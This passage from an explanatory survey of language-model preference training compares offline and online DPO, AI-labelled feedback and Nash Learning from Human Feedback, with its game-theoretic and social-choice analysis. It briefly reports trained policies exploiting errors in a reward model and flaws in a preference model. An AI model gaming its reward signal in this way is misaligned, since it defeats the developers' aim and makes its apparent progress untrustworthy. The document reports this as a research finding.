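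Tang and colleagues also found that offline training made the preferred responses in the dataset less likely. The formulas allow this, because h grows whenever the rejected response loses more probability than the preferred one. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has judged. Online training can catch bad ones once the policy starts to write them.

One remaining difference was that only the online runs used a separate preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this model accounts for part of the online advantage. In their tests, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3 percent, while iterative DPO, which collects new responses in a few large rounds, had 72.7 percent. They then trained a separate preference model on the original data and used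 its probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs. This raised the offline result to 68.0 percent, closing half the gap without new responses.

Two other studies avoid this problem by using the same judge for both kinds of training. One of them, *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), also kept the total number of labels equal. Learning from fresh responses raised DPO's win rate against human-written summaries from 72.0 to 77.2 percent, and its win rate on helpful dialogue from 82.2 to 90.6 percent. The model that supplied the labels also judged the results, which may inflate both methods' win rates.

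Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a larger effect with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their offline data came from the starting model, so the two methods differed only in whether the model generated new responses as it trained. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following with an AI judge, offline DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 53.2 percent and online DPO 83.1 percent. Updating the model that generates the responses only every ten steps gave 81.6 percent, so developers can get most of the benefit without updating it at every step.

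*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives some theoretical support. It proves, in a simplified setting with Bradley-Terry preferences, that learning only from the starting policy's responses can have an exponentially larger overhead than learning from the current policy's. Together with the experiments, this is good evidence that fresh responses help in their own right, but the large labeler probably also contributed to the margins in Guo and colleagues' main table.

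### When fresh responses hurt

Learning from fresh responses can make bad labels more damaging. When Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped 30 percent of the labels in their data, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4 to 49.1 percent. With 45 percent flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3 percent and offline DPO to 37.6 percent. Each round of new labels made the iterative policy worse, and it ended up well below the SFT model.

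The policy's own responses can also be poor material to learn from. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used one preference model to label both a fixed set of responses and fresh ones from the model being trained. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own responses and 3.1 from the fixed ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the fixed ones. But after a round of training on the fixed responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own and only 3.0 from more of the fixed ones. Phi-2, weaker still, got slightly worse when it started with its own responses.

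Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples early and high-quality ones later. A weak policy may never write a good response for the labeler to choose. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that online preference training can help a policy choose better among responses it already tends to produce, but has trouble reaching good behaviour the policy rarely shows. Starting with a fixed dataset and switching to fresh responses later seems sensible for weaker models.

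### Asking the labeler for more than a choice

OAIF uses only the labeler's choice, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, have the labeler score each response instead, as in direct RLAIF. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage A is its score minus the average. The method then fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, giving each one the weight

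(π₀(y | x) / πₜ(y | x))^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A / (α+β)).

Here πₜ is the current policy, α sets the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from πₜ. Better responses get more weight, and responses that have become much more common than they were under the SFT model get less.

He and colleagues found that scores agreed with human preferences more often than direct choices did for every labeler they tested. On summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 76.1 percent of the time with scores and 72.9 percent with choices. He and colleagues measured agreement separately for the two response orders and averaged the results, whereas Guo and colleagues averaged the labeler's probabilities before taking its choice. Averaging first can cancel out position bias, so direct choices might do better in OAIF than this comparison suggests.

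Direct Advantage Regression beat the SFT model on 98.3 percent of summaries, compared with 78.5 percent for online DPO. The gap was much smaller on helpful dialogue, 92.7 percent to 89.8 percent. Methods that used scores needed a third to a fifth as many labels as those that used choices. The weighting formula may not be the main reason for Direct Advantage Regression's result on summaries, because fine-tuning on the best-scoring response to each prompt won on 98.1 percent of them.

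Written comments contain even more information. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used them to get more out of a small number of expert judgments. A cheaper reward model guides most of the training. Periodically, an expert scores and comments on some of the policy's latest responses, and the team updates the reward model to match. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments.

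Training directly on the expert's scores improved the model, and Ye and Benton measured how much of that improvement their method could recover. For stories, fine-tuning the reward model on the comments and scores recovered about 80 percent of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Putting the expert's guidance in the reward model's prompt took fewer resources but recovered only about 35 percent on either task.

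The comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on the scores soon became unreliable, and the policy was exploiting its errors within 200 steps of each update. A reward model trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both.

In both tasks, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. Human experts may disagree with one another more and write less thorough comments, so the savings in human labour could be smaller.

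## What should a model aim for when people's preferences conflict?

AI labels and online feedback change who judges the responses and when, but they don't settle what a policy should do when people disagree about which response is better. RLHF fits one score to everyone's choices and trains the policy to maximise it. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed NLHF, which instead aims for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy.

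### Why one score is not enough

Even when each person's preferences are consistent, the majority's preferences can form a Condorcet cycle, which no set of scores can represent. For example, one person might rank three responses 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, while a second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and a third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people then prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

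Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers unless those preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model can fail even without a cycle, because its scores must also reproduce the size of each majority.

A reward model still produces scores when no set of scores can fit people's conflicting preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ideal Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the share of comparisons each would win against alternatives drawn at random from the data. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the data contain.

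Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, showed the effect by training a small Gemma 2 model to name a favourite colour. In their simulated population, two of every five people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Most people prefer blue to either alternative, but red wins 7 of the 15 pairwise choices, blue 6 and green 2, because nobody ranks red last. The RLHF policy almost always answered red. When the team removed green, the policy almost always answered blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. A policy trained with a self-play method from the same family as NLHF answered blue with or without green.

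### A game between two policies

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. With enough data, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on which other responses the data contain. Munos and colleagues therefore expect it to lose accuracy more slowly than a reward model as the policy changes.

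Averaging over prompts and over responses from two policies gives P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of π against π′. The objective is

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

For each candidate π, the inner step finds the opponent π′ that does best against it. The outer step picks the candidate with the highest win rate against that opponent.

This is a two-player game. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other picks π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, meaning any gain for one player is a loss for the other. Both players have the same options, so the best win rate either can guarantee is one half. If both play π*, neither can do better by switching, so the pair (π*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium.

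The payoffs add up to a constant only if swapping the two responses changes the preference probability from p to 1 − p. A preference model with position bias breaks this rule, and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) warns that several models in current use are not guaranteed to follow it.

In practice, each player also receives a KL penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the SFT model π₀. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Its guarantee applies to win rates after the penalties, so a policy further from the SFT model could still beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

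### A worked example

Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people who each care about only one comparison. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers response 1 to response 3, and type 3 prefers response 3 to response 2. Type 1 is slightly rarer than the others, with a share of 1/3 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the shares are 23.3, 38.3 and 38.3 percent.

People who don't care choose each response half the time. Response 2 therefore beats response 1 with probability 0.233 + 0.767/2 = 0.617. By the same calculation, 1 beats 3 with probability 0.692, and 3 beats 2 with probability 0.692.

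If the data contain all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.1 for response 1, −0.1 for response 2 and 0 for response 3. A policy that maximises reward picks response 1 every time, even though response 2 beats it 62 percent of the time. The equilibrium picks the three responses with probabilities 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233. Against this mixture, response 1 wins

0.383 × 0.5 + 0.383 × 0.383 + 0.233 × 0.692 = 0.5

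of its comparisons. The other two responses also win exactly half, so no opponent can gain an advantage. If type 1 became slightly more common than the others, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium would change only a little.

The difference is smaller in real RLHF, because a KL penalty also keeps the policy from always giving the same response. If the SFT model gave all three responses equal probability and the weight on this penalty were 0.1, the RLHF policy would choose response 1 about 67 percent of the time, response 3 24 percent and response 2 9 percent. Response 2 would still be the least likely, whereas the equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 the same probability.

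Maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when Bradley-Terry scores describe preferences perfectly. Suppose three responses score 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. (A strong KL penalty can have a similar effect.) Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, more than the third response's 0.69. But the third response beats the mixture 50.5 percent of the time. A very high score can raise the average reward a lot, but a response's win rate can't exceed 100 percent.

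### Finding the equilibrium with Nash-MD

The obvious method is self-play, in which the policy learns to beat its own current version. Self-play can cycle without converging, as in rock-paper-scissors. In many such methods the average of all past policies does converge, but using that average requires storing the past policies, which takes a lot of memory when each is a large language model.

Nash-MD, the main algorithm in Munos and colleagues' paper, avoids this by having the policy play against a mixture of itself and the SFT model. At step t, with step size η, the mixture is

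mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the two probabilities. Suppose there are two possible responses, the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the SFT model gives each 0.5. With a weight of 0.25 on the SFT model, the mixture gives them 0.84 and 0.16. The next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ)).

It starts from the mixture and raises the probability of responses that tend to beat it. Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size shrinks at the right rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)), so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound. Because the latest policy itself converges, developers need to keep only that policy and the SFT model.

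The proof assumes that updates are exact and that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. The bound is also loose when the KL penalty is small. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, the bound is still about 12.5 after 10,000 steps.

For language models, the team uses a policy gradient instead. The policy writes y, the mixture writes y′, and the update follows

∇ log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

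This is REINFORCE with one half as the baseline. The parameter β, which is separate from the coefficient of the drift penalty, sets the weight of the SFT model in the mixture. At β = 0 the method is ordinary self-play, and at β = 1 the policy trains against the fixed SFT model.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) argues that computing the exact mixture is intractable because there are too many possible responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time. This produces a different distribution over whole responses from the exact mixture, and they leave the effect of that difference to future work.

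They also tried Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This takes little memory, but averaging parameters only approximates averaging the policies.

### How well it summarised

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model to train smaller policies. They then compared the policies using the large version of PaLM 2 instead of human judges, with 2,000 samples for each pair.

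| Weight of the SFT model in the opponent (β) | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (fixed SFT opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The policy with β = 0.125 beat every other policy in the test. The policy trained only against the SFT model had the lowest win rate even against that model. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to that opponent and exploited flaws in the preference model. The Nash-EMA policies won between 32.0 and 51.0 percent of comparisons with RLHF.

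The authors say they did not set out to show one method is superior. The preference model was slightly more accurate than the reward model, at about 78 percent against 76 percent, which may have helped NLHF. The 59.8 percent result is also the best among twelve NLHF variants. Win rates against RLHF fall and then rise between β = 0.125 and 0.375, by more than the sampling error of about 2.3 points, so chance differences between training runs may have mattered too. A single language model judged every pair, so the test provides little evidence about how NLHF handles disagreement between people.

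### Online IPO is self-play

The IPO loss, one of the three that Guo and colleagues used for Online AI Feedback, turns out to lead to the same equilibrium. On a fixed dataset whose responses come from a policy μ, IPO's solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ),

the best policy against μ after the KL penalty. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied what happens when the responses come from the current policy instead. The solution must then satisfy

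π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

A policy that meets this condition is the best response to itself, so it is the Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's average update is the same as self-play's. Online IPO's individual updates may be less noisy, because it learns from both responses in each pair. Online DPO has no such general link to the equilibrium. With only two possible responses, for example, its solution differs from the equilibrium unless people are evenly split between them.

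Guo and colleagues' online IPO runs were therefore a form of self-play, with the AI labeler as the preference model. Any equilibrium they approached would reflect one labeler's preferences, not those of a varied population.

Training can fail to reach the right solution. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that self-play, and with it online IPO, converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, training may be unstable. They therefore divide training into rounds and add a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy, so the KL penalty no longer needs to be strong.

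Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the previous round's policy with a moving average of past parameters. It uses this average to hold the policy steady, while Nash-EMA uses a similar average as the opponent. Tiapkin and colleagues report competitive performance on synthetic games and in language model training. Their proofs require a well-behaved relationship between a model's parameters and its policy. They show that this condition holds for simple policies and some broader classes, but it may not hold for a large language model.

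### What the equilibrium guarantees

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium for a given prompt is a maximal lottery, the outcome of a voting rule that Kreweras introduced in 1965. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If no response does and there are no ties, the lottery randomizes among at least three responses. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, showed that this is the only voting rule allowing for chance that satisfies two consistency conditions. One is that if the rule selects the same lottery for each of two groups, it must also select that lottery for the two combined.

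Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how satisfied people would be on average. In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(y′))). With a larger s, people choose the higher-utility response more reliably. At s = 10, they choose a response whose utility is 0.2 higher about 88 percent of the time.

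They then measure each method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. For large s, NLHF's distortion is about s/2, and no method can do better if each person makes only one comparison. At s = 10, people could get as little as about a fifth of the highest achievable average under NLHF. RLHF's distortion is at least about s when the policy can differ from the SFT model by any amount, and it can grow exponentially with s when the policy must stay close to that model. The bound on NLHF's distortion still holds in that case, if NLHF is compared with the best policy that stays equally close.

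These are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't show how much typical users would gain. The lottery also has weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response does no harm, but a near-copy can change the outcome, however close it is. Language models produce many near-copies. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that small shifts in the make-up of the population can also change the lottery, and proposes optimising for the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

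### Do cycles matter in practice?

The case for NLHF depends partly on how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues simulated ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent of these divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that, as the number of responses grows, at least one cycle becomes almost certain and the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero.

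The proofs assume that people draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and that no response is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as another. Real prompts have many responses that nearly everyone would reject, and a preference cycle among those responses wouldn't matter. The assumptions are more plausible for good responses that differ mainly in wording or emphasis.

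There is little direct evidence from people. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection, although the votes did not fit a strict ordering of the models. But those votes compare models over many prompts, which could average out cycles among responses to a single prompt. Munos and colleagues' results contain a cycle in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the Nash-EMA policies, and that policy beat RLHF, but all three win rates were between 51 and 51.2 percent, well within sampling error.

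There is better evidence of cycles in AI judgments. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate of three-way cycles was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies in language models' choices. But a cycle in an AI labeler's preferences may be a mistake, in which case an equilibrium policy would vary its responses for no good reason.

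### Is a lottery fair to the person asking?

A user who asks a question once gets one response, drawn at random. The probabilities reflect disagreement in the population and nothing about that user. In the worked example, people of type 1 prefer response 2 to response 1, yet at equilibrium they get response 1 on 38 percent of requests. A model given their type could always return response 2.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig quote an earlier defender of maximal lotteries, who argued that "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery" but accepted that the public might need persuading. The argument seems strongest for requests such as story ideas, where variety is useful in itself. It is harder to accept for medical advice, where a user may act on a single answer.

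The equilibrium doesn't always protect minorities either. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium gives that response every time. In the colour example, the self-play policy always answered blue, the last choice of two people in five, while RLHF's answer was nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general feature of Borda scores, which favour broadly acceptable compromises, though these are sometimes bland. Which answer is better depends on whether one cares more about majority rule or about avoiding strong objections.

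Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to serve users with different preferences, including training separate reward models for different groups, adapting a model to each user, and showing several answers at once. Adapting to each user could narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. Several of these methods also require data showing which choices came from the same person, and a pool of anonymous comparisons lacks that information. Under mild assumptions, though, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, while one is not.
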